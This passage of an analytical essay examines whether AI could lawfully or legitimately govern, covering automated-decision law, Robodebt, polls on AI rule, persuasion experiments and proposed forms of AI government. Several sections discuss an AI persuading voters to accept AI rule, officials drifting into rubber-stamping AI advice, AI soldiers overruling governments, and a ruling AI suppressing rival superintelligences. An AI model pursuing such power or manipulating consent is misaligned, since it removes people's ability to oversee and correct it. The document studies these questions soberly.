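Wyoming's secretary of state objected to VIC because state law requires a candidate to be a qualified elector, someone entitled to vote, but local officials let Miller run under his own name. OpenAI cut off his access to ChatGPT for breaking its rules on political campaigning, so a private company did more to stop VIC than the election authorities. If Miller had won and found another chatbot, he could have followed its advice on everything and still been the lawful mayor.

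Several American states have denied AI legal personhood, the status that lets a company own property, sign contracts and sue. Idaho passed such a law in 2022, North Dakota in 2023 and Utah in 2024. Without it, an AI can't hold office or a budget in its own name. These laws also make it harder for officials to blame the machine, because a person or company has to answer for what the AI does. But they don't prevent a governor from approving whatever an AI recommends, and a legislature could repeal them with an ordinary vote.

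### Rights to a human decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. It makes exceptions for contracts and explicit consent. A government can also authorise such decisions by passing a law with suitable safeguards, so Article 22 puts conditions on automated government but doesn't forbid it.

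The word "solely" gives agencies a reason to add an employee who approves every automated decision. Courts have partly closed this loophole. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a credit score from the German company SCHUFA can itself count as an automated decision if a lender relies on it heavily. That year, an Amsterdam appeal court found that human reviewers had little more than a symbolic role in Uber's dismissal of drivers for suspected fraud.

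The EU's AI Act tries to make human review more meaningful for "high-risk" systems, which include many that governments use for benefits, policing, border control and courts. The people who oversee these systems must have the training and authority to interpret the results, reject them and stop the system. These duties aren't in force yet. The EU postponed them in 2026, and for most public services they will apply from December 2027.

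Policies that require human oversight of algorithms may also ask too much of the reviewers. Ben Green examined 41 such policies in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) and concluded that people mostly can't provide the oversight they require. Reviewers would have even more trouble overseeing a superintelligence, and a parliament would similarly struggle to know when to dismiss one.

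### How much power a legislature may give away

Caputo (2025), in *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, looks for guidance in American administrative law, the rules that control government agencies. Like advanced AI, agencies know more about their subjects than the legislators who created them, and they may drift from their original purpose. Caputo mainly discusses decisions about how to regulate AI, but the same rules bear on other government decisions.

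Congress must give an agency an "intelligible principle" to follow, and must be especially explicit when it delegates a major question. Agencies must also give their real reasons, consider the evidence and let the public comment on proposed rules. A judge who can't assess the chemistry behind a pesticide ban can still check whether the agency did these things. Caputo suggests some decisions, such as how the military may use autonomous AI, might have to stay with people or under their close supervision.

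A law telling an AI to adjust emission limits to meet a fixed national target would probably contain an intelligible principle, while a law telling it to govern well probably wouldn't. But the Supreme Court has struck down laws for lacking such a principle only in 1935. Requiring an AI to give reasons may also be less useful if it can produce a convincing argument for any decision. Caputo is more hopeful because researchers may learn to inspect an AI's reasoning more directly than anyone can inspect an official's.

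A 2025 US Supreme Court ruling suggests that courts might require little human involvement. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) relies on a private company's estimates to set a charge on phone companies, and the charge takes effect if the FCC does nothing for 14 days. Critics said the FCC was rubber-stamping the company's work. The court upheld the arrangement 6–3, partly because the FCC kept the power to reject the estimates. The same reasoning might allow an AI to produce similar estimates.

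Australia requires more explicit permission. In its *Instructor Guidance Note* (2026), the Office of Parliamentary Counsel tells officials that legislation must expressly authorise a computer to make decisions under a statute, and must name a person with ultimate responsibility. The law then usually treats the computer's decisions as that person's own. This gives people somebody to hold responsible, but the law can also treat a minister as having made a million decisions she has never seen.

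Requiring a human mind behind every decision also has drawbacks. In 2018 an Australian court held that a computer-generated letter about a man's tax bill wasn't a decision, because no official had reached a conclusion about the bill. The man, who had relied on the letter, lost his case.

### Whether governments adopt AI slowly

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will spread only as fast as organisations can change, however quickly the models improve. Factories took about forty years to get the full benefit of electricity, because owners had to redesign their buildings and the way people worked. Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption to be slowest where mistakes are dangerous, because organisations there want evidence that AI is safe and regulators require it. If they are right, people would have decades to find out what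 goes wrong before an AI could run a state.

Robodebt doesn't fit this argument well. The proposal went to the minister on 12 February 2015, a Cabinet committee approved it on 25 March, and the scheme began operating that year. The scheme used basic arithmetic, so it can't show how soon governments would trust a frontier AI model. But it suggests that caution depends on who bears the consequences of mistakes. A hospital that buys dangerous software can expect lawsuits from its patients, whereas Robodebt's errors fell on people who could rarely afford a lawyer, and the government expected to save money.

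The Robodebt scandal has not stopped Australia from automating more decisions. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended considering a consistent legal framework for automation and a body to audit it. Kate Chaney, an independent member of parliament, says the government accepted both recommendations but has implemented neither. The Attorney-General’s Department's *Use of automated decision making by government* counted 46 instances of primary legislation that authorise automated decisions.

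A recent dispute in Australia concerns an automated tool that sets the level of home care for older people. The Medical Republic's *No more Robodebt* reports that staff couldn't override the tool even when they believed its result was wrong. According to Chaney, the government gave way only after complaints, an Ombudsman's investigation and a revolt in the Senate, and its fix covers only results that are "clearly incorrect". That still took less than a year, so Australia's institutions may have become quicker to react.

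A 2026 bill on disability support goes further than the home-care tool. The government's fact sheet, *Changes to the NDIS Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations) Bill* (Department of Health, Disability and Ageing, 2026), describes automating administrative tasks such as processing claims, and an amendment that requires officials to publish details of certain automated arrangements at least seven days before they start. But the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2026) points out that the bill also covers decisions that need discretion, such as how much support a disabled person requires. Kate Chaney has proposed a bill that would require human oversight of high-risk decisions. The government is working on its own safeguards, so it is unlikely to support her bill, according to Chaney's *Push for path to appeal computer determined health care* (2026).

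### Whether people would refuse an AI that governed well

Supporters of AI rule can reply that these institutions rightly rejected bad systems. Robodebt gave wrong answers, SyRI's critics couldn't check it, and the Dutch tax authority's model treated foreign nationality as a sign of risk. Rejecting them doesn't show that a society would turn down an AI that was accurate, open and fair. Court cases are also a biased sample, because people don't sue over a correct, prompt tax refund. Most of the systems behind Australia's 46 provisions have never had a scandal on the scale of Robodebt.

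Opponents can answer that accuracy doesn't make a system lawful. The Australian statute called for actual fortnightly income, so averaging would have broken the law even if its estimates had usually been close. The court in The Hague could also have objected to a secret profile that worked well. This answer is correct, but it may not stop a determined government for long. Australia has no national bill of rights, and if parliament had changed the law in 2015, as the department's lawyers had advised, Amato would have had a much weaker case. European treaty rights are harder to get around, though the Dutch government could have answered much of the court's objection by publishing how SyRI worked.

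A more accurate system would also give courts fewer chances to intervene. Robodebt had enough victims to support a class action, and many could prove the mistake with old payslips. If a better system made a million decisions a year and got one in 10,000 wrong, only 100 people a year would have grounds to complain, and they would probably never meet. That would be a great improvement on Robodebt. But an AI whose mistakes nobody could recognise would also face few lawsuits, so the public couldn't treat a lack of lawsuits as proof that it was governing well.

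Courts are also poorly placed to stop delegation by drift, in which officials gradually stop questioning an AI's advice. There may be no statute to strike down, and a human signs every decision. The SCHUFA and Uber rulings show that judges can examine how a decision was actually made, but only if someone sues and can find out how the reviewers worked. This would be much easier to find out if the agency recorded how long reviewers spent on each case and how often they disagreed with the software. But those records could be used against the agency, so it is unlikely to keep them unless the law requires it.

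### Correction in autocracies

Autocracies can also stop an automated system, sometimes much faster than democracies do. In June 2022, officials in Henan turned bank depositors' health codes red. People complained online, and within about two weeks the authorities had punished five officials. In late November that year, protests against pandemic controls broke out in several Chinese cities. By mid-December the government had shut down the national app that tracked people's travel.

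In both cases the leadership chose to act, and nobody could have forced it to. In Henan, the authorities punished the people who had misused the codes but left the system in place. The government had other reasons to end its pandemic controls, including a weak economy and a variant it was struggling to contain. Human Rights Watch reported in 2019 that a police platform in Xinjiang was flagging people for things as ordinary as using too much electricity. No Chinese court is known to have ruled against the platform.

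Judges' independence from the government explains more of the difference than the wording of the law. China's Personal Information Protection Law of 2021 lets people refuse solely automated decisions that have a major effect on them, much as Article 22 does. But the Communist Party oversees the judges who would enforce that right against the state, whereas the Australian government couldn't dismiss the judge in Amato's case for ruling against it.

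Officials in an autocracy may still resist automation for their own reasons. Soviet ministries, for example, blocked OGAS to protect their own power. But an official in an autocracy who objects on behalf of the public takes a much greater risk. In Australia, tribunal members could keep ruling against Robodebt even while ministers ignored them, and their decisions were still on file when a new government investigated the scheme.

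## What surveys and experiments show about public consent

Robodebt's victims fought a system that nobody had asked them about. An AI government would meet less resistance if most people wanted it, because they could elect politicians who would change any law that prevented it. Polls suggest that most people in democracies don't want it now, although many like the idea of AI replacing some of their politicians. These polls measure whether people would accept an AI government, not whether it would have the right to rule. Their results depend heavily on how much power respondents are asked to give the AI.

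### Polls on giving power to AI

In January 2021, nearly two years before ChatGPT, a research centre at Spain's IE University surveyed 2,769 adults in nine European countries, China and the United States. It asked how they would feel about cutting the number of national parliamentarians and giving those seats to an AI algorithm "that would have access to your data to maximise your interests". The university's *European Tech Insights 2021* (2021) reports that 51% of Europeans were in favour, but only 16% strongly. Support reached 66% in Spain and 75% in China. Most people in Germany, the Netherlands, Sweden and Britain were opposed, as were 60% in the United States.

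IE University's press release, *1 in 2 Europeans want to replace national MPs with robots*, overstated the result, because the survey question would have left some human members in parliament. The question also described an algorithm that served the respondent's interests, so people who said yes were approving of an AI that worked as intended.

In a more recent American poll, Blue Rose Research asked slightly more than 2,000 adults about futures that AI companies present as good. *Building an unpopular world* (Teslo, 2026) reports that 59% rejected living in a world run by superintelligent AI and 68% wanted humans to make all major decisions. It also reports that 58% said they would push a button to stop AI from advancing.

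Teslo is a critic of handover and thinks the results may support a pause in AI development. But the results are hard to explain away, because the questions assumed that the technology had worked. The people who didn't reject AI rule didn't all favour it. When Blue Rose asked about a world without work, 65% rejected it, 20% welcomed it and 15% were unsure.

The Associated Press and the research centre NORC polled 2,140 American adults in September 2026. The Los Angeles Times article *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* reports that 64% thought AI was developing too fast and 8% too slowly. About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. That view would rule out a permanent handover, but someone who holds it could still want an AI to write the budget, as long as voters could dismiss the AI.

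The results look more favourable to AI in the Global Dialogues, a survey series by the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit that studies public input into AI. The project questioned more than 6,000 people in 70 countries over seven rounds. The project's *How the World Lives with AI* reports that 37% agreed that AI could make better decisions on their behalf than their government representatives, and that 58% trust AI chatbots more than elected representatives.

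The 58% figure may be misleading. Project Liberty's *Who do you trust more* (2025) describes it as the share who trust their chatbot to act in their best interests, compared with 28% for elected officials. If that is right, the share who trust a chatbot but not their officials could be as low as 30%. Family doctors ranked above chatbots, so trusting someone in this sense doesn't necessarily mean wanting to be governed by them. The sample in each country is also small. Collective Intelligence Project's *A global snapshot of trust and AI* lists rounds of about 1,000 people, or around 15 per country. They answered through an AI-enabled interface, which may have put off people who dislike AI.

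### Some seats or all power

IE University found in 2019 that a quarter of Europeans would prefer AI to politicians for making policy decisions, according to the World Economic Forum's *Would AI be better at governing than politicians?* (2019). Support seems to have doubled by 2021, but IE University had asked in 2019 about replacing politicians as decision-makers, while its 2021 question about parliamentary seats involved replacing only some of them. Support is higher still when the AI's share is small and fixed. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) cites a 2024 study in which more than 60% would approve of giving AI 25% of the weight in a decision and politicians 75%.

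An ideal AI doesn't always win more support than a realistic one. In October 2025 IE University asked 3,010 adults in ten European countries to choose between a human boss who sometimes makes mistakes and a flawless AI boss, and 90.3% chose the human (*European Tech Insights 2025*, 2025). Most people have had a boss, and respondents may have pictured one they could argue with or ask for a day off. People have less direct contact with a parliament, so the result may not apply to government.

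| What the AI would do | Who answered | Share in favour |
|---|---|---|
| Have 25% of the weight in decisions | Sample in a 2024 study | Over 60% |
| Take some parliamentary seats | Europeans, 2021 | 51% |
| Make better decisions than representatives | People in 70 countries, 2025 | 37% |
| Make policy instead of politicians | Europeans, 2019 | 25% |
| Be a flawless boss | Europeans, 2025 | 9.7% |

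These surveys differ in date and country as well as wording, so the table can't show how much the wording mattered. *Democracy by algorithm?* (Pickering, Hansen and Sunahara, 2025) offers a better comparison because the same people answered two questions. In November 2024, respondents in Britain and Japan rated their support for "AI supporting parliamentarians to take better decisions" and for "AI or robots taking decisions for politicians" on a scale from 1 (do not support at all) to 5 (support completely).

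| Country | People analysed | AI helps MPs | AI decides for politicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | 990 | 2.12 | 1.40 |
| Japan | 2,117 | 2.48 | 2.21 |

Even the idea of AI helping MPs scored below the middle of the scale in both Britain and Japan. Nearly four in five British respondents gave AI decision-making the lowest possible score. Pickering and colleagues left out anyone who answered "don't know" or skipped a question, which removed about a quarter of the British sample and a fifth of the Japanese one. Their results are therefore weak evidence about undecided people, whom a campaign for AI rule would most want to reach.

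Many people are undecided about AI. When Gallup asked people in several countries whether AI made them more hopeful or more worried, many refused to pick one. A woman in India said she was "70% hopeful and 30% worried". The 2021 question on parliamentary seats offered four answers, from strongly in favour to strongly against, but no "don't know" option, which other questions in the same survey had. Some of the 35% of Europeans who were "somewhat in favour" may therefore have had no real opinion.

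### Whether distrust of politicians leads to support for AI

A democracy that stalls and disappoints its voters might seem the most likely to hand power to an AI, and researchers at IE University thought their results fit this view. Diego Rubio, who ran the university's centre in 2019, said that year's finding probably had to do with growing mistrust of governments and politicians, TechCentral reports. In Sharecast's *Over 50% of Europeans want to replace lawmakers with AI* (2021), Oscar Jonsson, the centre's academic director, similarly blamed a long decline in people's belief in democracy.

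Many respondents to the 2021 survey may have been expressing a low opinion of MPs rather than a high opinion of algorithms. Although 51% of Europeans would give an AI seats in parliament, only about 30% preferred an AI to a human for deciding on their own welfare payments. Someone who trusted an algorithm to make the country's laws should also trust it to decide a benefit claim.

But the surveys that have checked found no sign that people who distrust their government support AI government more than others do, as they should if distrust of politicians led people to want it. In Japan, Pickering and colleagues found that people who trusted the government were slightly more willing to let AI make decisions. Someone with complete trust scored only about 0.3 points higher on the five-point scale than someone with none, after allowing for age, education and a few other differences. In Britain,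 trust was linked to more support for AI that helps MPs, but had no significant link with support for AI that replaces them.

The OECD found a similar pattern in 2025, when it asked people how confident they were that government agencies using AI would achieve six things, such as cutting costs and treating everyone fairly. According to the OECD's *Trustworthy artificial intelligence in the public sector* (2026), 35% weren't confident about any of them. People who trusted their government tended to be more hopeful about its use of AI, but high-trust countries weren't consistently more hopeful than low-trust ones. In the Oxford Internet Institute's *New report calls for decisive government action to help build public trust*, the political scientist Helen Margetts similarly concludes from a survey of 3,727 British adults that enthusiasm for AI is strongly related to trust in public institutions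 to manage it.

This makes sense if people expect politicians to buy the AI, write its instructions and decide when to obey it. A voter who thinks the procurement agency is corrupt has little reason to trust the agency's chatbot, as Albania's experience shows. People also expect government AI to differ from a good official. In the OECD survey, more people were confident that AI would improve services (43%) than thought it would treat people fairly (35%) or that agencies would be open about using it (34%).

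An AI that was independent of the government might appeal more to people who distrust politicians. But somebody would still have to build it, and only about 34% of people in the Global Dialogues trusted AI companies. Morning Consult's *AI Trust Report 2026* (2026) found that the share of Americans who distrusted AI companies to use AI responsibly was 14 percentage points larger than the share who trusted them, though the gap was larger for the federal government.

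Support for AI in government may depend more on what people want from democracy than on how much they trust politicians. A 2023 study by Pascal König, cited by Pickering and colleagues, found that Germans who wanted citizens to participate in politics were more sceptical of AI in government, while those who cared mainly about efficient results were more open to it. People with populist views, who distrust elites almost by definition, were sceptical too. Political leanings are a poor guide to support across countries. In Britain, people on the right were more supportive of AI making decisions, but in Japan the difference between left and right wasn't significant.

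### Comparing Chinese and American answers

In 2021, 75% of Chinese respondents but only 40% of Americans favoured giving some parliamentary seats to an algorithm. The survey had roughly 250 respondents per country, so each figure could be off by about six points by chance, which is too little to explain the 35-point gap. But respondents in the two countries may have understood the question differently.

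Americans who give up members of Congress lose representatives they can vote out. Chinese citizens would lose very little power if an algorithm took some of the seats in the National People's Congress, because they don't directly elect its members and it seldom does more than approve what party leaders have already decided. *AI and Democracy*, a column in Open, calls the Chinese answer unsurprising for a different reason, that AI rule would derive its legitimacy from results. The survey didn't ask people for their reasons, so we can't tell from it which explanation is right.

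Fear may also affect what people tell a pollster. In *Do Chinese Citizens Conceal Opposition to the CCP in Surveys?* (2024), Erin Baggott Carter, Brett Carter and Stephen Schick compared direct questions with list experiments, in which some people saw a list of harmless statements, others saw the same list plus a sensitive one, and everyone said only how many they agreed with. The difference between the two groups' averages estimates support for the sensitive statement without anyone revealing their opinion of it. More than 90% of people supported the Communist Party when asked directly, but only 50–70% did in the list experiments. It isn't clear which way fear would push answers about AI. Saying yes might sound loyal, because the government promotes AI, or disloyal, because it implies that the country's deputies are replaceable.

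Chinese respondents are also much more positive about AI in general. *Plural Voice Attribution* (2026) cites figures from Stanford University's AI Index, in which 83% of people in China and 39% in the United States saw AI as more beneficial than harmful. This 44-point gap is wider than the one on parliamentary seats. The simplest reading is that Chinese respondents like AI more, and there is little evidence that they particularly want it to govern them.

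### Experiments on who makes the decision

Polls can show that people prefer human politicians, and experiments can measure how changing one feature of a government at a time affects people's views. In *Artificial intelligence for political decision-making in the European Union*, Starke and Lünich (2020) randomly assigned 572 people in Germany to read about one of three ways of deciding the EU's budget: by politicians alone, by an AI alone, or by both together. The participants then judged how much say citizens had, how fair the process was and how good the results would be.

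Participants thought citizens had the most say when politicians decided alone. But they rated the fairness of the process and the quality of the results about the same when politicians worked with an AI. They tended to regard decisions by the AI alone as illegitimate. This fits the British and Japanese surveys and suggests that people might accept AI as a partner in government without much protest. If an official gradually stopped questioning the AI, it would still look to the public as if the two were deciding together.

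The participants in 2020 were reading a description of an AI, so the experiment can't show how they would judge a system after living with its budgets. A newer experiment, *Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), tests how people respond to hearing about the benefits of AI and then about the risks of depending on it. Some participants read about officials handling tasks in areas such as tax and welfare, and others read about AI doing routine parts of the work with clear benefits. Reading about the benefits raised people's trust in government by 0.36 standard deviations and lowered their sense of control by 0.25.

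Other participants read about one of three problems with delegating work to AI: people might be unable to understand its decisions, challenge them or take the work back. Reading about any one of these increased the feeling of lost control by 0.84 to 0.89 standard deviations. If the answers follow a bell curve, a typical person who had read about one of the problems felt less in control than about 80% of those who hadn't. Those who had read about a problem were also substantially less willing to delegate tasks to AI.

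The same people could therefore support or oppose government AI depending on which facts they had just read. A government promoting a new system is least likely to advertise the facts about reversing a delegation. The paper on the experiment describes a possible "failure-by-success", in which early benefits hide the longer-term risks. Safeguards can increase support. Pickering and colleagues cite a 2023 British experiment by Laszlo Horvath and others, in which people preferred AI services that were accurate and transparent and allowed appeals.

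An AI government would also need the consent of people who lose from its decisions, like the households whose hospital closed in the imaginary budget. *AI and Collective Decisions* (Fulay, 2026) describes a system meant to help with this. An AI interviewer asks people about their own experiences of a policy issue, and the system then lets them explore other people's experiences alongside the predicted support for each policy. In a randomised experiment, all 181 participants saw decisions that went against what they wanted. Those who explored the experiences considered the decisions more legitimate and had more trust.

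The losers' greater acceptance of decisions is encouraging for democracy if it came from learning why others disagreed with them. It is also slightly worrying, because the decisions were no better for the losers than before. A ruler could use the same tool to make people accept a bad decision. The sample was small, and the participants didn't lose anything as important as a hospital.

### The Habermas Machine

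The best-known attempt to use AI to find agreement among citizens is Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine, named after the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues tested it on more than 5,000 people in Britain (*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, 2024). Small groups considered questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. Each person wrote an opinion, and a language model drafted several statements meant to represent the whole group. A second model predicted how each member would rank the drafts, and the system used these predictions to choose the draft that would do best in a vote. The members then criticised that draft, and the AI revised it.

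Participants preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and found them clearer and less biased. Group members' views also moved closer together after the process. The revised statements gave extra weight to criticism from the minority, so they didn't just repeat what the majority thought.

A preference of 56% to 44% is modest, and the human mediators were ordinary participants with a financial incentive rather than professionals. More importantly, the AI wrote statements and had no power to act on them. Participants risked nothing by agreeing that a paragraph about the voting age was fair, whereas a real law would benefit some people and harm others. The system also could not check facts, so a group that shared a mistaken belief could have agreed on a well-written statement that repeated it.

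Knowing that an AI is in charge may also put people off. In the German survey experiment in *Artificial Intelligence in Deliberation* (2025), people were less willing to join a discussion run by AI than one run by humans, and they expected the AI-run discussion to be worse. This is compatible with the earlier finding, since people can dislike the idea of an AI mediator and still like what it writes. If that is common, opposition to AI in government might fade once people had tried it. But people who stayed away would have no say in the statements the others agreed on.

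### Whether an AI could talk people into accepting it

A system that can write a statement most people accept may also be able to change what they want. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with human persuaders in four experiments, covering 18,978 written conversations with 6,923 people. The humans included world championship debaters and the winners of an online persuasion tournament. The AI was reliably more persuasive, even though some of them chose their own topics, did research beforehand, practised for hours and could win £1,000.

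In the last experiment, the AI competed with professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm at raising money for Save the Children, and was more than three times as effective. People gave real money, so the AI changed what they did as well as what they said. Its advantage seemed to come from supplying more information faster. When the researchers limited it to human speed and length, expert humans could match it after coaching.

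A vote for AI rule might therefore reflect the AI's skill at arguing for itself. Suppose 59% of voters plan to vote against AI rule in a referendum, and an AI then talks to each of them. If it changes the minds of one in six of these opponents, the "no" vote falls to about 49% and AI rule wins. No experiment has tested whether an AI could do this, and people may be harder to persuade about their own right to vote than about a charity.

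Supporters of AI rule could answer that campaigns are supposed to inform people, and that voters who change their minds after hearing good arguments have consented freely, but that answer depends on whether the information is true. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), an earlier study of nearly 77,000 people, Hackenburg and other colleagues found that techniques that made AI more persuasive also tended to make its claims less accurate. An aligned AI might refuse to mislead anyone, but voters would have to rely on its honesty before deciding whether to trust the AI.

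Opponents could use AI as well, and two equally good persuaders might cancel each other out. But the contest wouldn't be equal if the AI that would govern was more capable than any other, or if one company supplied both campaigns. AI also has an advantage over a canvasser at the door, because people already have relationships with these systems. In the Global Dialogues, 43% said they used AI for emotional support every week, and 44.5% felt more certain of their beliefs after talking to it, against 4.8% who felt less certain.

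### What people say and what they would do

Support for AI politicians in surveys hasn't carried over to elections. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* reports that a candidate called the AI Mayor won about 4,000 votes in the Japanese city of Tama in 2018, but only 516 in 2022. Denmark's Synthetic Party, which took its programme from a chatbot, didn't collect enough signatures to get on the ballot. Both were novelties, like the chatbot candidates in Wyoming and Brighton, so their results are weak evidence of how voters would treat a superintelligence with a good record.

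A crisis could change people's minds quickly. President George W. Bush's approval rating rose from 51% to 90% in the two weeks after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and Americans soon accepted security powers that would have been hard to pass that summer. A country losing a war or a fight against an epidemic might similarly accept an AI commander that 59% of its people now reject. Opposition could also grow, if people blamed AI for the crisis. A survey taken in calm times can't show which would happen, and describing an imaginary emergency to respondents wouldn't frighten them as a real one would.

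Years of good results could slowly raise public support for government by AI. Before Stockholm tested a charge for driving into the city centre in 2006, only about a third of residents supported it. The trial lasted seven months and cut traffic sharply. The charge then stopped, so residents could compare life with and without it, and in a referendum that September a little over half voted to bring it back. In *The Stockholm congestion charges* (2014), the transport researcher Jonas Eliasson reports that support later rose to around 70%.

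Today's opposition to AI rule might fall in the same way after a successful trial. But Stockholm could suspend its congestion charge and see what happened, and drivers could tell for themselves whether the roads were clearer. Suspending an AI government for a few months would be much harder, especially after officials had forgotten how to do its work. After thirty years of AI government, many voters would have known nothing else, so 90% support in a poll would be weak evidence that they would have chosen it.

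In experiments by Berkeley Dietvorst and colleagues, published in 2015, people who had watched an algorithm make mistakes often avoided it afterwards, even when they had seen it outperform a human. A governing AI with a long record of success could therefore lose public support after one visible disaster, even if human ministers would have caused more disasters. The effect would depend on whether people could still act on their loss of confidence.

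Voters may also never get to express a preference. Robodebt and the independence of the Bank of England were introduced without a referendum, and a gradual handover inside ministries or a seizure of power would not require one either. Most Americans want the government to keep AI under human control, but about four in ten trusted neither main party on AI in the September poll by the Associated Press and NORC.

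## Proposals for what would replace existing governments

If voters got a say, they would need to know what they were choosing. Scott Alexander described five forms of AI rule on Astral Codex Ten in October 2026, from an AI army that protects an elected government to an AI that decides everything. He warns that the subject is speculative and close to science fiction, but his forms are specific enough for a voter to ask who would make the laws, who would command the army and how she could remove the ruler.

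### An AI army that guards the constitution

In the mildest proposal, people still elect the politicians who make the law. AI soldiers take orders from those politicians but are loyal above all to democracy, so they wouldn't help a president who tried to stay in office after losing an election. Alexander thinks this is necessary because AI will replace the workers and soldiers whose refusal to cooperate stops a tyrant today. Democracy would then have to survive every attempt to seize power, since a single success would end it. If a few officials controlled the army and had a 1% chance of seizing power each year, democracy would have about a 37% chance of lasting a century.

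Alexander calls this form "Kemalist AI", after Kemal Atatürk, who founded the Turkish republic. Turkey's generals saw themselves as guardians of his secular state, and they forced out elected governments in 1960, 1971, 1980 and 1997. The military regime hanged the prime minister it had overthrown in 1960. This history makes the idea less reassuring, because soldiers who will defend a constitution against elected leaders also have to decide when those leaders have broken it.

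AI soldiers might be fairer judges than Turkish generals, who had careers and budgets to protect, but some cases would still be hard. In the disputed US presidential election of 2000, the Supreme Court voted five to four to stop a recount in Florida. An army loyal to the constitution would have accepted the ruling, because the court interprets the constitution, while one loyal to democracy might have asked which candidate more Floridians had voted for. Requiring the soldiers to follow court rulings would make them more predictable, but a president who filled the court with allies could then control the army too.

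Under a more cautious design, AI soldiers could refuse an order but never remove a government. If a president ordered a coup, the soldiers would refuse, and Congress and the courts would deal with him. The soldiers could still make a serious mistake by refusing a lawful order in wartime, but a country could recover from that more easily than from an army overthrowing its government in error. Voters could replace the politicians as they do now. Changing the army's loyalties would take something like a constitutional amendment, and would work only if the soldiers recognised the amendment as lawful.

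A democracy could reach this form more easily than an autocracy. Legislators who fear the next president have a reason to vote for it, much as parties that expect to lose office create independent courts. An autocrat would be building an army that might turn against him. However, he could use the same design but make the AI soldiers loyal to his party, just as China's army already serves the Communist Party rather than the state.

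### An elected AI president

Even if soldiers were loyal, corrupt politicians could still write the laws. Alexander imagines them winning elections with AI-optimised propaganda, then giving the country's wealth to their friends. He suggests a constitutional amendment that would let an AI run for president. His imaginary candidate, "Claude 10", would have well-developed views about when to follow its own conscience and when to defer to the public.

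The amendment would need approval from two-thirds of each house of Congress and 38 of the 50 states. Congress would still pass the laws, but the AI would command the armed forces. Voters could reject the AI after four years, and Congress could impeach it before then.

Those rules assume that a president remains the same person. The US Constitution bars anyone from being elected president more than twice, but it is unclear whether Claude 11 would count as a new candidate after Claude 10 had served two terms. The company that made the AI could also retrain it between elections, changing the president's judgement without a vote. Congress could prevent this by freezing the model and giving the only working copy to an independent body. But then nobody could quickly fix a fault that appeared in office, so the country would need a human vice-president ready to take over.

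An election is also a weaker check on a candidate that can out-argue everyone else. Alexander's AI can't lie, but voters would have to trust that this is true. The election might be fairer if they limited the AI's campaign to writing at human speed and length. In persuasion experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, coached human experts could match an AI under those limits.

Sam Altman described another kind of AI ruler on Joe Rogan's podcast in 2023, well before his recent statements about human control. It would speak with every citizen, learn in depth what each wanted and look for decisions that suited the country as a whole. The historian Jill Lepore gives a reason to be wary of this in *The Artificial State*, a 2024 *New Yorker* essay. She argues that privately owned software is already reducing citizenship to online responses to carefully tested messages. A ruler that learned everyone's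 wishes in private conversations would also know how to change them, and citizens wouldn't need to talk to each other.

An autocrat could give an AI the title of president much faster than a democracy could amend its constitution. But the autocrat would probably keep the power, and the AI would be president in name only.

### A personal representative for every citizen

In a 2018 TED talk, the physicist César Hidalgo proposed replacing politicians with software. Each citizen would have an avatar that learned her views from data she chose to share and voted on bills for her. She could pick its algorithm in an open market and decide whether it voted automatically or needed her approval first.

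Hidalgo, Jairo Gudiño and Umberto Grandi later tested a small part of the idea. They asked Brazilians about policies from the programmes of the two main candidates in the 2022 presidential election, trained language models on some of the answers and had the models predict the rest. The models predicted answers better than a rule that assumed people always agreed with the candidate on their political side. In an early version of the study, the predictions were right 69–76% of the time and were more accurate for liberal and college-educated people.

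Errors of that size might do little harm if they affected both sides equally. Suppose 60% of citizens support a bill and the avatars guess each citizen's position correctly 75% of the time. The bill would get 55% of the votes and still pass. But if the avatars guessed correctly for only 60% of its supporters and still 75% of its opponents, the bill would get 46% and fail. A group whose positions the software predicted less accurately could lose votes it should have won, and each member would see only her own avatar's mistake.

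In Alexander's version, which he calls a "parliament of angels", each citizen's AI would vote as she would if she were smarter, better informed and willing to negotiate for thousands of hours with everybody else's AIs. She might train it by writing essays, filling in a questionnaire or naming a pundit she mostly agrees with, and she could always override it. Alexander complains that interest groups in California keep proposing ballot measures with misleading titles. His made-up example is an End Homelessness Act that gives one cent to ending homelessness and $10 billion to the group behind it. The AIs would read far enough to find the $10 billion, which few voters would do.

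This version is harder to correct than Hidalgo's. A citizen can correct an avatar that wrongly predicts her vote. But if the avatar is supposed to be wiser than she is, a vote she dislikes might result from a fault in the AI or from something she missed, and she would have to understand the bill to know which.

In *The Perfect Politician*, the philosopher Ted Lechterman argues that proposals for AI in politics rest on different assumptions about why democracy is valuable. If democracy is mainly a way to turn people's existing preferences into laws, avatars that accurately voted for them would improve it. But if people are also supposed to form their opinions by arguing with each other, avatars would replace those arguments, which are the most important part. For example, a woman might change her mind about closing a clinic after her neighbour described how it would affect him, but an avatar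 trained on her old opinions could have voted before they spoke.

Somebody would still have to carry out the laws and command the army, perhaps human officials or the AI soldiers in Alexander's mildest form. Citizens could remove their representatives one by one, which is easier than removing a president. But if most people used models from the same company, a single flaw could affect a majority of the votes.

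A democracy could introduce avatars gradually and compare their votes with the results of real referendums before giving them any power. An autocrat might like them as a private opinion poll, but his citizens would have good reason to train their avatars to praise him.

### An AI night watchman

Alexander's AI night watchman is named after an old term for a minimal state. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick defended a state that protects people from violence, theft and fraud, enforces contracts and does little else. An AI in that role would leave taxes, schools and marriage to human governments. It might step in only if somebody started a war or built a weapon that could kill millions. It would presumably also have to stop anyone from building a rival superintelligence, since a rival could defeat it.

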